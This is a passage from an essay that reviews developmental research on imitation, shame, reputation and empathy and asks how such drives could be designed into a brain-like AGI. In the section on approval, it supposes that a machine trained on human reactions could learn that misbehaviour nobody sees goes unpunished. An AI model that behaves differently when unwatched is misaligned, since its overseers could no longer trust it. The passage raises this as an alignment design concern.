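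Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) showed 106 babies 11 different displays at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Earlier studies had usually compared only a few gestures. With more comparisons, the team found that babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else. In 2018, Meltzoff and other researchers replied that the tests had serious design flaws. They also re-analysed the data and reported that babies did copy tongue movements. Oostenbroek's team rejected the re-analysis.

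Even if babies reliably stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it, they might not be imitating. The psychologist Susan Jones found that four-week-olds also stick out their tongues more when they hear music, so babies may just do this when something excites them.

A meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues (2021) combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. On average it found a fairly large effect, 0.68 of a standard deviation, but results varied widely between studies. The identity of the researchers explained the variation, while none of the 13 differences in method that the team examined did. Some laboratories may have found the right conditions for newborns to imitate, or their choices in collecting and analysing data may have produced the effect. This pattern makes newborn imitation weak evidence for an inborn ability to copy.

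Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn to imitate. A baby sees her own hand as she moves it, so she learns to link the sight of the movement with the feeling of making it. She can't see her own face, so she needs help from mirrors and, above all, from adults who copy her. When she smiles and her father smiles back, she sees a smile while making one. After enough of these experiences, seeing a smile brings to mind the movement that produces it.

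Heyes and her colleagues tested part of this idea in adults. When people watch someone else's index finger move, the muscles of their own index finger normally become slightly more ready to move. The researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After the training, seeing an index finger move prepared the little finger instead. Experience can therefore change these links, but an experiment on adults cannot show that babies are born without them.

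Heyes accepts that babies have an inborn interest in faces and voices and find other people's company rewarding. Her argument is about the ability to match movements, not the wish to copy somebody. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could probably let it learn the matching, since it could watch itself through a camera much as a baby watches her hand. They would still have to decide what would make it want to copy anyone.

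### Copying by training and copying by desire

Programmers could avoid that question by training a machine directly to reproduce behaviour. They would show it what a person did in some situation and adjust it until it did the same. Language models are trained this way when they learn to predict human text. The adjustments do not depend on whether the machine wants to be like the person. If the person in the examples always taps the jar with a feather, the machine learns to do that too, and if the examples include a teenager rebelling against her parents, it learns to copy her rebellion.

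The alternative is to give the machine a reward that makes it want to be like certain people. Byrnes thinks human imitation always works through wanting. Sometimes a person already wants the outcome, as when a boy who wants an apple sees someone take one from a cupboard and goes to the same cupboard. At other times he admires someone, and whatever that person does begins to seem like a good idea. A boy with no interest in skateboarding may want to try it if all the cool children at school take it up.

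A machine that copies because it wants to can weigh copying against other plans and drop it if another looks better. A girl who wants to be like her brother may stop admiring him after she sees him kick a dog. She may also find a new hero, or decide that she would rather keep her toys than share them as he does. She can then stop copying him without anyone retraining her. A machine trained directly to reproduce his behaviour has no such wish to lose, so someone would have to train it again or give it other goals that override the habit.

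This freedom could let the machine reject its teachers' bad habits and, in a situation that no example covered, consider what an admired person would do. But if a norm rests only on admiration, the machine may lose the norm when it stops admiring the person. If it came to admire someone worse, it might adopt that person's norms instead.

The designers would also have to define what being like someone means. Researchers have already rewarded simulated agents for matching a demonstrator's behaviour, which is easier to score than admiration. A machine rewarded for matching movements might learn a father's gestures but miss that he was angry and chose not to hit anyone. To reward it for adopting his rule against hitting, the designers would need a signal tied to the machine's own concept of that rule, which brings back the symbol grounding problem.

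### Learning by immersion

Children learn many things without seeming to want to. They pick up the grammar of their language long before they know it has one. Between about eight and twelve months, they also begin to search for hidden objects, which suggests they know the objects still exist. Some people take Heyes's work to suggest that much of culture passes to children this way. If kindness did too, it might be more durable than a habit that depends on reward, and a machine might become kind simply by growing up among kind people.

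Byrnes doubts that culture teaches babies that hidden objects still exist, because chicks raised without any other animals behave as if they know this. He also argues that kindness differs from such background knowledge. In every culture, it has occurred to someone to be cruel or to lie. People choose whether to be kind or honest each time they deal with one another, and the choice depends on what they want.

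This reply is convincing for a norm against hitting, since every three-year-old has thought of hitting, but less convincing for norms whose alternatives rarely come to mind. A child may eat beef and never dog for years because nobody around her has served dog. She needs no reward to keep to that norm until someone offers her dog. Then she needs a reason to refuse, and knowing what people around her usually eat is not enough unless she cares about being like them or about the dog. A machine that searched widely for plans would come across such alternatives much sooner than a child does, and immersion alone would give it no reason to reject them.

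## Approval and shame: why a child minds what others think

A girl who has never eaten dog may refuse it just because she can picture the disapproval on her parents' faces. Over about the first five years, most children come to want other people to think well of them and to dread being thought badly of. Babies look at a parent's face to learn about the world, and later also to learn how they themselves are doing.

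### Checking a parent's face

In 1985 the psychologist James Sorce and his colleagues put one-year-olds on a "visual cliff", a glass-topped table with what looked like a 30-centimetre drop under the glass. Each baby's mother stood at the far side with either a happy or a frightened expression. 74% of the babies who saw the happy face crawled across, while none of those who saw the frightened face did. Psychologists call this use of another person's reaction social referencing.

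*Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) gives several reasons to be careful with this result. About 40% of the babies dropped out. Most never looked at their mothers before crossing. In the frightened-face group, 11 of the 17 babies went over the edge and then turned back, which they could do only because the glass held them up.

Karasik and her co-authors tested 30 babies on a real, adjustable drop of up to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch anyone who fell. The mothers used words, gestures and expressions to encourage or discourage their babies. Babies with months of practice at crawling or walking took their mothers' advice mainly when the drop was hard to judge. Babies who had just learned to walk followed it inconsistently, and walked off drops that were far too high for them. In earlier work with slopes, 18-month-olds ignored their mothers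 when a slope was clearly safe or clearly too steep. When they wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they took advice on shallow slopes too.

These babies used their mothers' frightened faces to learn about the drop, which they could do without caring what their mothers thought of them. But when a mother frowns because her child has hit someone, the frown is about the child. To be bothered by it in the right way, the child has to understand that her mother is unhappy with her.

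### Becoming the object of attention

To test whether a child recognises herself, researchers secretly put a mark on her face and place her in front of a mirror. She passes if she touches the mark on her own face. Many children first pass between 18 and 24 months. Lewis, Sullivan and Weiss gave this test to 27 children aged 9 to 24 months and 44 children aged 22 months, and put them in situations meant to embarrass them (*Self development and self-conscious emotions*, 1989). According to Penn State's textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, the children who recognised themselves showed embarrassment and the others did not.

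Babies a few months old sometimes smile and look away when an adult compliments them. In *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, Nikolić and Hepach (2026) think this could be an early form of embarrassment, but point out that nobody has ruled out simpler causes such as overstimulation. They distinguish this early form from embarrassment at being judged, which seems to appear at age three or four.

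Toddlers already adjust their behaviour to what an adult likes. Sara Botto and Philippe Rochat, psychologists at Emory University, gave 144 children aged 14 to 24 months a toy robot that moved when someone pressed a button on a remote control. In one experiment, an adult said "wow" after using one remote and "uh-oh" after using another. IOL's *how toddlers change their behaviour to please us* reports that, while she watched, the toddlers were about twice as likely to use the remote she had liked. In another experiment, toddlers worked the robot an average of 7.7 times in front of a woman who liked it and 5.7 times in front of one who did not.

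Botto (2020), in *Emergence and Cognitive Correlates of Evaluative Audience Perception*, then looked for the abilities behind this in 59 toddlers. Only those who recognised themselves, had some grasp of other people's minds and understood that there was a right way to do things changed their behaviour when the experimenter was watching. They tended to produce the result she had liked while she watched and the one she had disliked once she turned her back. Those who switched to the disliked result had not internalised her dislike of it. It is still unclear which abilities a child needs, because the sample was small and another study found a different pattern. In one of the experiments in *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation*, with 51 infants, passing the mirror test did not predict who would behave differently when watched.

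Pride appears around the same time or a little later. Three-year-olds smile and straighten up more after solving a hard puzzle than an easy one. It is less clear whether pride needs an audience. Riddell, Nikolić and Kret (2025), in *Putting the Social in Emotions*, filmed 71 children of about four, 71 of about nine and 73 adults while they sang a song and solved a puzzle. The participants later watched the recordings, either alone or with two researchers in the room. When the researchers were present, participants' cheeks warmed slightly more while they watched themselves singing, a sign of blushing, and the older children and adults also said they felt more embarrassed. The researchers' presence made no difference to participants' pride in the puzzle. Nikolić and Hepach describe another experiment in which five-year-olds held themselves more upright after helping someone, especially when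 two adults were watching.

### Reputation at five

By age five, children will give up something they want so that another child won't think badly of them. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested 96 five-year-olds, 24 in each of four situations. In the stealing task, a child received four of the five stickers she needed to complete a sheet. Another child's sheet lay beside her, with several copies of the sticker she was missing. The experimenter then left the room, leaving some children alone and others with a slightly older child from a different nursery group, who sat 1.5 metres away and watched. Children stole a sticker in 24% of trials when alone and 4% when watched.

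In the helping task, the child had a spare sticker that she could keep or leave for the next child, who would need it. Children left it in 11% of trials when alone and in 28% when an unfamiliar child watched, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The watching child could not punish anyone, so fear of adults is a less likely explanation, though a child might still have worried that the watcher would tell an adult.

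The team gave 14 chimpanzees a similar choice. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to move food into or out of a low-ranking female's reach. In some trials a high-ranking male watched. The chimpanzees helped in 34% of trials when he was there and 36% when he wasn't, and stole in 20% and 23% respectively. This suggests that his presence made no difference, but the chimpanzees had little temptation to resist, which weakens the comparison with children. A child who stole got the sticker she was missing, while a chimpanzee who "stole" only moved the food to where nobody could eat it.

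Concern for reputation can begin before age five. In *Early Reputation Management*, three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* found that five-year-olds cheated less at a guessing game, even when alone, if an adult had told them that they had a good reputation. But concern for reputation does not always make children behave better. In another experiment, children aged three to five lied more if an adult had told them that they had a reputation for being smart. *Being honest won't pay* (2025) reports that children of about five keep most of their stickers and then exaggerate to another child how many they gave away.

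### Embarrassment, guilt and shame

Psychologists usually distinguish embarrassment, guilt and shame, though people often use the words loosely. Embarrassment follows a minor slip or unwanted attention, such as tripping in front of the class. Guilt is about something one has done, usually to somebody. A girl who breaks her brother's toy truck feels guilty if she thinks, "I broke it and now he's sad," and ashamed if she thinks, "I'm a bad person." Shame can also follow a failure that harms nobody, and it gets worse in front of an audience.

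In the 1990s researchers began giving toddlers a toy that they had secretly rigged to break, and telling them it was one of the experimenter's favourites. Some children tried to mend it and admitted breaking it, while others looked away and avoided the experimenter. In later studies, the children who tried to make amends also helped the experimenter more often with another task, and those who avoided her helped less often. These studies had no comparison group, so the children who avoided her may have been upset or afraid rather than ashamed.

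Better-controlled experiments support a link between guilt and repair. In one, either a child seemed to knock down someone's block tower or an adult did. Three-year-olds did more to repair the tower when they thought they had knocked it down, but two-year-olds did not. In another, researchers measured children's pupils, which widen when a person is alert or upset. After a three-year-old accidentally caused harm, her pupils shrank again if she repaired it herself but stayed wide if someone else did. Sympathy for the victim cannot fully explain this, because the victim was equally well off either way.

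June Tangney, an American psychologist, has done the most to argue that guilt is more useful than shame. She gives people questionnaires about everyday mishaps and asks how they would react. In her studies, people prone to guilt tended to accept responsibility and want to make amends, while people prone to shame more often wanted to hide, or became angry and blamed others. In 2014 she and her colleagues reported that among 476 jail inmates, those more prone to guilt were less likely to offend again in the year after release. Shame predicted more reoffending to the extent that it was linked to blaming others, but less once the researchers controlled for that link.

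Critics object that part of the finding is built into the questionnaires. In one item, a person breaks something at work and hides it. Wanting to get it fixed counts as guilt, and thinking about quitting counts as shame. Someone who picks the first answer has already said that she favours repair, so finding that she favours it elsewhere shows little about guilt. Shame can also lead to better behaviour. Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, cite evidence that ashamed people appease others and act generously as well as hide and lash out. Most of the research on children is also Western, and East Asian cultures are more accepting of shame. The jail study is harder to explain away, because the wording of the questionnaire could not determine who would be arrested a year later. Guilt probably does lead to repair more reliably than shame does, but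 the contrast is less sharp than Tangney's early work suggested.

### What shame keeps track of

The evolutionary psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues think shame evolved to protect people from devaluation, which happens when others learn something bad about a person and come to care less about her welfare. If so, the shame people expect to feel should match how badly others would think of them. His team asked some people how ashamed they would be of various acts, and different people how negatively they would view someone who did them. The two sets of answers matched closely in the United States, India and Israel, and later in 15 small-scale societies. How negatively Americans viewed an act also predicted how ashamed Indians and Israelis said they would be of it.

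Those acts ranged from missing a target in a throwing game to cheating on a spouse, so a rough sense of right and wrong might have been enough to produce the match. Leroux and colleagues therefore used finer distinctions, with 76 Americans and 62 Indians. They took 25 actions and put each one in three settings, such as yelling at a rock concert, on the metro and in a library. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

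| Setting | US: others' disapproval | US: own shame | India: others' disapproval | India: own shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 1.95 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 4.15 |
| Mildly disgraceful | 3.09 | 3.20 | 4.48 | 4.57 |
| Disgraceful | 4.39 | 4.83 | 4.97 | 4.87 |

Within each row, shame was also higher for the scenarios that drew more disapproval. The Indian averages are odd, since they imply a fair amount of shame about yelling at a rock concert. Perhaps the Indian participants used the scale differently, or some answered carelessly.

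A rival theory holds that shame follows a person's own judgement of her failings. These surveys cannot easily separate her judgement from other people's, because people mostly share the opinions of those around them. To separate them, Theresa Robertson, Sznycer and others (2018) had people play a game in which each could contribute to a common pot. Players whom the others excluded felt more ashamed, even if they had contributed generously, so rejection can cause shame in someone who has done nothing wrong.

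The agreement between cultures fits the idea of an inborn system for tracking others' opinions, but does not establish that one exists. Every society punishes people it disapproves of, so a child with no special system for shame could learn from experience which acts bring trouble and give the same answers as an adult. The participants were adults imagining situations, and they had had decades to learn this. The match between countries may also mean only that people everywhere dislike theft and cheating. Embarrassment appears early and fairly regularly in toddlers, which is somewhat better evidence of an inborn drive, though the toddlers were mostly Western and had already been through a year or two of praise and scolding.

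### Whose opinion counts

The behavior that a drive to win approval encourages depends on what other people approve of. If a boy's friends admire honesty, he will want them to see him being honest, but if they laugh when he trips a smaller child, the same drive will reward him for cruelty. In the 1990s Thomas Dishion and colleagues filmed about 200 boys of 13 or 14, each talking with a friend. Boys whose friends laughed along when they talked about breaking rules were more likely to become delinquent over the next two years. Boys already heading for trouble may have chosen such friends, so the study cannot show how much the laughter contributed.

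Whose opinion matters to a child also changes as she grows up. Thomas Berndt (1979) asked American schoolchildren how they would respond in imagined situations where their parents or friends urged them to do something. Deference to parents fell steadily with age. Willingness to join friends in something antisocial rose until about 14 or 15 and then fell.

These feelings also seem to grow stronger in adolescence. In 2013 Leah Somerville and her colleagues put 69 people aged 8 to 22 in a brain scanner and told them that someone their own age was watching them through a camera. Participants only had to lie there, but embarrassment increased with age into adolescence. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) had people play a driving game alone or with two friends. Teenagers took many more risks when their friends were present, while adults over 24 did not. So parents who have relied on a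 child's wish to please them may find that, as a teenager, she mainly wants to please her peers.

### Specifying the drive

A machine with a drive like this would have to detect when a person is evaluating it. A hardwired circuit might pick out a frown or a cold tone of voice. But these expressions may be about something else. The mother in the visual cliff experiment was frightened of the drop, and a teacher may frown because she has a headache. The machine would have to work out whether the displeasure concerns something it did, which requires learned concepts of itself and of the other person's thoughts. This makes the symbol grounding problem harder than it was for the gosling, which only had to recognise a mother.

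The designers would also have to decide what makes the bad feeling stop. If it stops when the disapproving person is out of sight, the machine will learn to avoid her, like the toddlers who avoided the experimenter after her toy broke. If it stops only when the machine has put things right, the machine will learn to repair what it breaks.

Each person's opinion also needs a weight. A child cares more about her mother's opinion than a stranger's, and may even enjoy annoying someone she dislikes. The designers could fix the weights so that the machine's teachers always count most, which would prevent a shift like the teenager's toward her peers. But, as with a permanent attachment, the machine would keep giving its teachers' opinions the most weight even if they turned out to be cruel.

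The designers would also have to choose between a machine that wants approval and one that wants to deserve it. Adam Smith drew this distinction in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759): "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely." The five-year-old who exaggerates how many stickers she gave away wants approval, but by Smith's standard she should get no pleasure from it, because she knows she did not earn it.

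According to *The evolution of shame and its display*, the shame a person anticipates reflects how much others would devalue her, weighted by the odds that they will find out. On Sznycer's theory, then, shame alone does not make a child want to deserve approval. Suppose a girl values a toy truck at 2 points, and her mother's opinion of her would drop by 10 points if she hit someone to get it. If her mother is sure to find out, the expected loss is 10 points and the girl leaves the truck alone. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is only 1 point, and she hits. The designer of a brain-like AGI could leave out the odds and count the full 10 points every time, so that the AGI always acts as if its teacher will find out everything.

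It would be hard to train a machine to behave well when nobody is watching. People react only to what they see, so a machine that learns from their reactions will also learn that unseen misbehavior brings no disapproval. Byrnes thinks that people feel some reluctance even when they are sure to get away with something, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which someone caught them. But a machine that got away with things often enough might lose that reluctance. In Byrnes's model, people also find it slightly rewarding just to imagine an admired person's approval, which is how he explains pride.

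A sincere wish to deserve approval can still lead a child to behave badly, depending on whose approval the child wants. A boy who wants to be worthy of a violent gang may hit people even when nobody from the gang is there to see it.

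## Empathic distress: why another's pain bothers a child

A boy who hits someone to be worthy of his gang may still feel bad when his victim cries. Psychologists call this empathic distress, which means feeling bad because someone else appears to feel bad. A child can feel it even when nobody else is watching. A parent who says "Look, you've hurt him" relies on this distress and hopes it will make the child want to comfort the other boy, but it may only make the child want to get away from him.

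### Hoffman's stages

Psychologists long doubted that very young children could feel for others. Zahn-Waxler (2006) recalls in *Becoming Compassionate* that psychoanalysts and followers of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget both saw small children as egocentric. One theory held that a child could not develop a conscience until she had resolved her early sexual and aggressive impulses.

From 1975 on, the American psychologist Martin Hoffman proposed an earlier timetable. In his account, a newborn who hears another baby cry starts crying too, because she cannot tell the other baby's distress from her own. Around her first birthday, she may respond to another child's fall by burying her face in her mother's lap, as if she had fallen herself. During the second year she understands that the other child is the one in pain, but assumes that he needs whatever would comfort her. Hoffman described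 a toddler who fetched his own mother to comfort a crying friend, even though the friend's mother was there. By two or three, a child begins to work out what the other person needs. Later in childhood she can also respond to someone's general situation, so she may pity a seriously ill boy even while he is laughing.

Hoffman thought the main change came in the middle of the second year, when children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror. He argued that a child can be concerned for someone else only once she sees herself as a separate person.

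### Contagious crying

In 1971 the psychologist Marvin Simner played sounds to three-day-old babies. They cried most when they heard a baby about their own age crying, and less when they heard white noise, an artificial cry or an older baby's cry. Other researchers have since found much the same. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites evidence that infants can also distinguish recordings of their own cries from those of another baby, which counts against Hoffman's idea that they confuse the two.

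But crying is an unpleasant noise, and babies may cry at it for that reason alone. The early experiments played crying for four to six minutes, and the babies usually became upset only after two or three. In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, Ted Ruffman and colleagues (2019) showed two-year-olds a crying baby and also a calm baby with white noise as the soundtrack. The toddlers' faces looked slightly, and about equally, negative in both cases.

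*Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025) used a closer comparison. It tested 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months in a Ugandan city, a rural part of Uganda and the north-east of England. Each baby heard a minute of crying and a minute of either laughing, babbling or a siren edited to rise and fall in loudness as crying does. The babies looked and sounded more upset during the crying than during the siren, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Their nose temperature, which shifts with emotional arousal and was measured with a thermal camera, also changed about a quarter of a degree more during the crying than during the siren. But it changed about as much during laughing, so the temperature result shows that other babies' voices arouse them, but not that they feel distress.

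These are small differences, and a siren as loud as crying may still be less unpleasant to hear. Babies probably do respond to something in crying besides the noise, but getting distressed when another baby cries is not the same as caring about that baby.

### When concern appears

Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues did much to support Hoffman's timetable. In a 1992 study, they followed 27 children through their second year. Mothers reported how their children reacted when someone was upset, and mothers and researchers sometimes pretended to be hurt. As the year went on, the children comforted and helped people more often and in more ways, and those who recognised themselves in a mirror tended to show more concern.

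Zahn-Waxler later helped to challenge that timetable in *Caring babies* (Davidov, Paz and colleagues, 2020), which followed 165 Israeli babies. Researchers visited them at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. At each visit, the mother pretended to hurt her finger, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and the baby watched a video of another baby crying. Coders rated the baby's concern from 0 to 3, looking for signs such as a furrowed brow, a sad face or leaning towards the victim.

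At three months the babies averaged 0.64 for people in distress and 0.25 for neutral scenes, such as their mother reading aloud. At six months the scores were 1.02 and 0.27. Based on Hoffman's theory, we would expect three-month-olds mainly to become upset themselves, but about two-thirds never did. None of the babies tried to help at three or six months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% at 18 months. Babies who showed more concern early on were more likely to help at 18 months.

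A furrowed brow is hard to interpret, though. 69% of the three-month-olds also smiled during at least one of the three episodes, and some of those smiles seemed to come from confusion. Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, objected that a mother reading aloud is much less surprising than a mother in pain, so babies might frown at any sudden emotion. They used the same rating scale with 127 babies in Germany, but compared an experimenter crying in pain with one laughing loudly at a book. Their estimates imply these average scores for concern:

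| Age | Crying experimenter | Laughing experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10 months | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 14 months | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 18 months | 1.22 | 0.07 |

The difference at six months was statistically significant, but both scores were close to zero. At that age, babies who scored higher for concern also tended to be more upset, which suggests that the scale was partly measuring their own distress. Babies who showed more concern for their mothers did not also tend to show more for the experimenter until they were 18 months old.

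Babies react to other people's distress well before their first birthday, but clear evidence that they are concerned for the other person starts at about 14 months. Hoffman expected this concern to emerge at roughly that age, though the change looks more gradual than his stages suggest.

Comforting is easier to recognise than concern. In *Early empathy development*, Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025) studied 44 babies in rural Uganda and 49 around York in England. When their mothers pretended to be hurt, 16% of the Ugandan babies and 9% of the British babies comforted them at nine months, for example with a pat or a hug. At 18 months, the figures were 37% and 25%. Almost no babies comforted their mothers after the same accident if the mothers showed no pain. At 18 months, only 12% of the Ugandan babies and 7% of the British babies comforted an experimenter. Unlike in the Israeli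 study, concerned looks at nine months did not predict comforting at 18 months.

Most toddlers in these studies therefore comforted nobody, even when someone was crying right in front of them. They may comfort others even less in daily life. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* found that, in their ordinary surroundings, children under three mostly ignored a crying classmate.

The German team's findings do not settle whether concern is innate. The team's university, LMU, said in its press release *Developmental psychology* that it is not, because children with more sensitive mothers became more concerned for a stranger in their second year. But the mothers' sensitivity predicted only one of the six changes in concern that the team examined, and mothers also pass on their genes, so the link could be partly genetic. The late appearance of concern doesn't show that children learn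 it from their parents either, since puberty starts much later and nobody has to teach it.

### Leaving or helping

A child who feels bad when she sees someone crying can feel better by leaving or by helping. If she is mainly upset for herself, which psychologists call personal distress, leaving works well. If she is worried about the other person, which they call sympathetic concern, only help will relieve her worry, because the person will still be hurt after she leaves.

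The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues (1981) used this difference to find out which feeling makes people help. Forty-four female students watched a recording of an actress, believing it was live footage of a young woman called Elaine receiving painful electric shocks. To vary how much concern the students felt, the team told some that Elaine shared their interests and values and others that she did not. Some students expected to watch all ten rounds of shocks and others only the first two. After the second round, the experimenter asked each student if she would take Elaine's place.

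Among students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64% offered to take her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did if they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82% offered if they had to keep watching and 91% if they could leave. The first group seems to have helped mainly to stop feeling bad, while most of the second wanted Elaine's shocks to stop.

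Each group had only 11 students, and leaving might not have ended every unpleasant feeling, since a student who identified with Elaine may have expected to feel guilty afterwards. Another psychologist, Robert Cialdini, argued that feeling for someone makes people sad, and that they help others in order to feel better themselves. Batson ran many more experiments to rule out such explanations. The results are good evidence that some adults help for the other person's sake, but it is hard to exclude every selfish motive.

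Small children cannot reliably describe what they feel, so Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues looked for physical signs. The heart tends to slow when a person pays attention to something outside herself and to speed up when she is anxious. Anxiety also causes sweating, which researchers can measure by how well the skin conducts electricity. In a study published in 1989, children and adults watched a film about a mother whose children had been hurt in an accident, and could then offer to help the family. Those whose hearts slowed during the film tended to offer more help. Children whose faces showed distress tended to offer less, and what children said about their feelings did little to predict how much they would help. A slower heart may only mean that someone is interested, so researchers cannot identify concern from heart rate alone.

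Too much empathic distress can thus interfere with helping. Davidov and Paulus disagree about when concern begins, but both teams think that a child must control her own arousal to attend to someone else. In the German study, babies' distress at the crying experimenter rose between 10 and 14 months and then fell sharply by 18 months, while their concern kept rising.

### Helpers and hinderers

Babies might also judge how people treat one another. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When the babies were allowed to reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence of an inborn moral sense.

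*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf and colleagues, 2012) proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies may have liked the helper because they associated it with the fun of bouncing. In reply, *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) reported that babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. If it didn't, babies had less reason to think it was trying to get up the hill.

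Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 babies chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger test by 37 laboratories in ManyBabies, an international network for infant research. The analysis included 567 babies, some of whom saw the climber while others saw the characters push a lifeless object. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, about what we would expect by chance.

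That is strong evidence against the preference in the hill experiment, at least between about 5 and 10 months. The preference may still exist in other situations. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used videos in which one puppet dropped a ball, a second returned it and a third took it away. Babies looked longer at the helper. When either the helper or the puppet that took the ball acted out of character once in five times, the preference became unreliable or disappeared. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpers across many experiments.

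Babies may look longer at a puppet without liking it, so their preference for helpers may be weak or nonexistent. Even a strong preference would not show that they cared about the victim, since a baby might prefer a helper because she expects it to be nice to her.

### Rats and mice

If animals with much simpler minds also help companions in distress, the drive to help probably does not depend on human culture. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cagemate locked in a clear tube that opened only from the outside. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 rats whose tube was empty or held a toy.

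In 2014 the same group reported that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. After living with one rat from another strain, they freed strangers from that strain too. Rats raised from birth with only another strain freed rats of that strain but not of their own.

Bartal's rats may just have wanted company. In a 2014 experiment by Alan Silberberg and colleagues, rats did not learn to free a companion if it came out into a separate compartment from the start. Bartal's rats kept opening the tube when they could not meet the freed rat, but by then they had already learned to open it. They may also have been trying to relieve their own distress at a companion's alarm. In a later experiment, rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing companions but still opened a tube to get chocolate, which suggests that this distress was part of the motive.

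Rats also choose food for others. In experiments by Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015), a rat got the same food whichever side of a maze it chose, but on one side its partner got food too. Most rats came to prefer that side if the partner had shown that it wanted the food. But they gave up nothing by choosing it, and they may just have been drawn to the side where their partner was most active.

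In 2025 Wenjian Sun and colleagues reported that mice groomed unconscious cagemates, bit at their mouths and pulled out their tongues. This opened the unconscious mouse's airway and helped it wake sooner. The mice did this more for mice they knew than for strangers, and usually removed an object the researchers had put in the unconscious mouse's mouth. They could have been investigating a cagemate that had stopped responding, without knowing that they were helping, even though the behavior looks like first aid.

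*The emergence of human prosociality* concludes that it is still an open question whether any other species feels concern. But the rodent studies suggest that a companion's state can move an animal to act without much understanding, and that an animal's upbringing affects whom it will help.

### The case against empathy

Bloom, who worked on the original helper study, later argued in his book *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings makes us worse at morality, because it draws our attention to one person we can see, often someone like us, and leaves us indifferent to large numbers of people. An experiment by Batson and colleagues (1995) supports his argument. Participants heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children who had a stronger claim. Of the participants asked to imagine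 how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) argued that morality does not need empathy, since people condemn tax evasion, for example, without picturing a victim. He thinks anger and guilt underlie moral judgements and motivate people more strongly than empathy does. He also thinks parents can teach these feelings by punishing a child or withdrawing affection.

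Bloom recommends compassion, by which he means caring about people without feeling what they feel. That is close to sympathetic concern, so his argument applies mostly to personal distress. But the people who moved Sheri up the list were concerned for her, and they still treated the other children unfairly. Hoffman accepted that empathy favours people who are familiar or nearby, and thought that children also need principles such as fairness to correct this bias.

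Prinz may well be right that adults can make moral judgements without empathy. But a child who feels guilty only about what her parents punish can learn to feel just as guilty about befriending someone they despise as about hitting him. If his pain bothered her, she would have a reason not to hit him that does not depend on her parents' opinion.

### What a machine would need

Programmers could easily write a circuit that punishes a machine whenever it hears crying. But the circuit would also react to recordings and fail to respond to anyone who suffered quietly. It should respond to the machine's beliefs about how someone feels, which raises the symbol grounding problem again.

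In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain why belief matters. If a learner felt bad only while it could see the spider, it would soon learn to close its eyes. He thinks the brain avoids this by learning to recognise thoughts that resemble seeing a spider, which then also set off the innate reaction. In the same way, a person can feel bad about a friend's illness without seeing the friend. A machine's bad feeling should stop only when the machine has good evidence that the person is better. Even with this rule, the machine might learn to avoid thinking about people who suffer.

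The designers would also have to make the feeling strong enough that the machine wouldn't ignore people, but not so strong that it might neglect everything else to relieve the person in front of it. Byrnes considers this the main truth in Bloom's book. The machine would therefore need to weigh one person's distress against what happens to others, including people it never meets.

Another choice is whose distress counts. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward applies to friends, and in his model it is weaker towards people who seem unimportant. A machine that grew up with only one group of people might come to care only about them, like the rats that freed only rats of the strain they had grown up with.

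The dispute about babies partly determines how much of this the programmers would have to write. If Paulus is right, they might need to build in only a reaction to other people's distress, and let concern grow out of it as the machine learned about people from responsive caregivers. If Davidov is right that concern is present from the start, they might have to write it in directly.

A machine motivated to help would still have to learn how. Byrnes notes that sympathy can lead people to give others what they would want themselves, as Hoffman's toddler did when he fetched his own mother for another child. A machine that had never been tired or ill would know even less about what comforts a person, and it could not find out by considering what would comfort itself.

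## How caregivers turn the drives into norms

When a three-year-old hits another child to get his truck, her father can respond in several ways. He can threaten to send her to her room, which works if the threat frightens her. He can turn away and refuse to speak to her, which upsets her because she is attached to him. He can tell her he is disappointed and praise her the next time she waits her turn, which matters only if she wants his approval. Or he can point out that the other child is crying because she hit him, which relies on her empathic distress.

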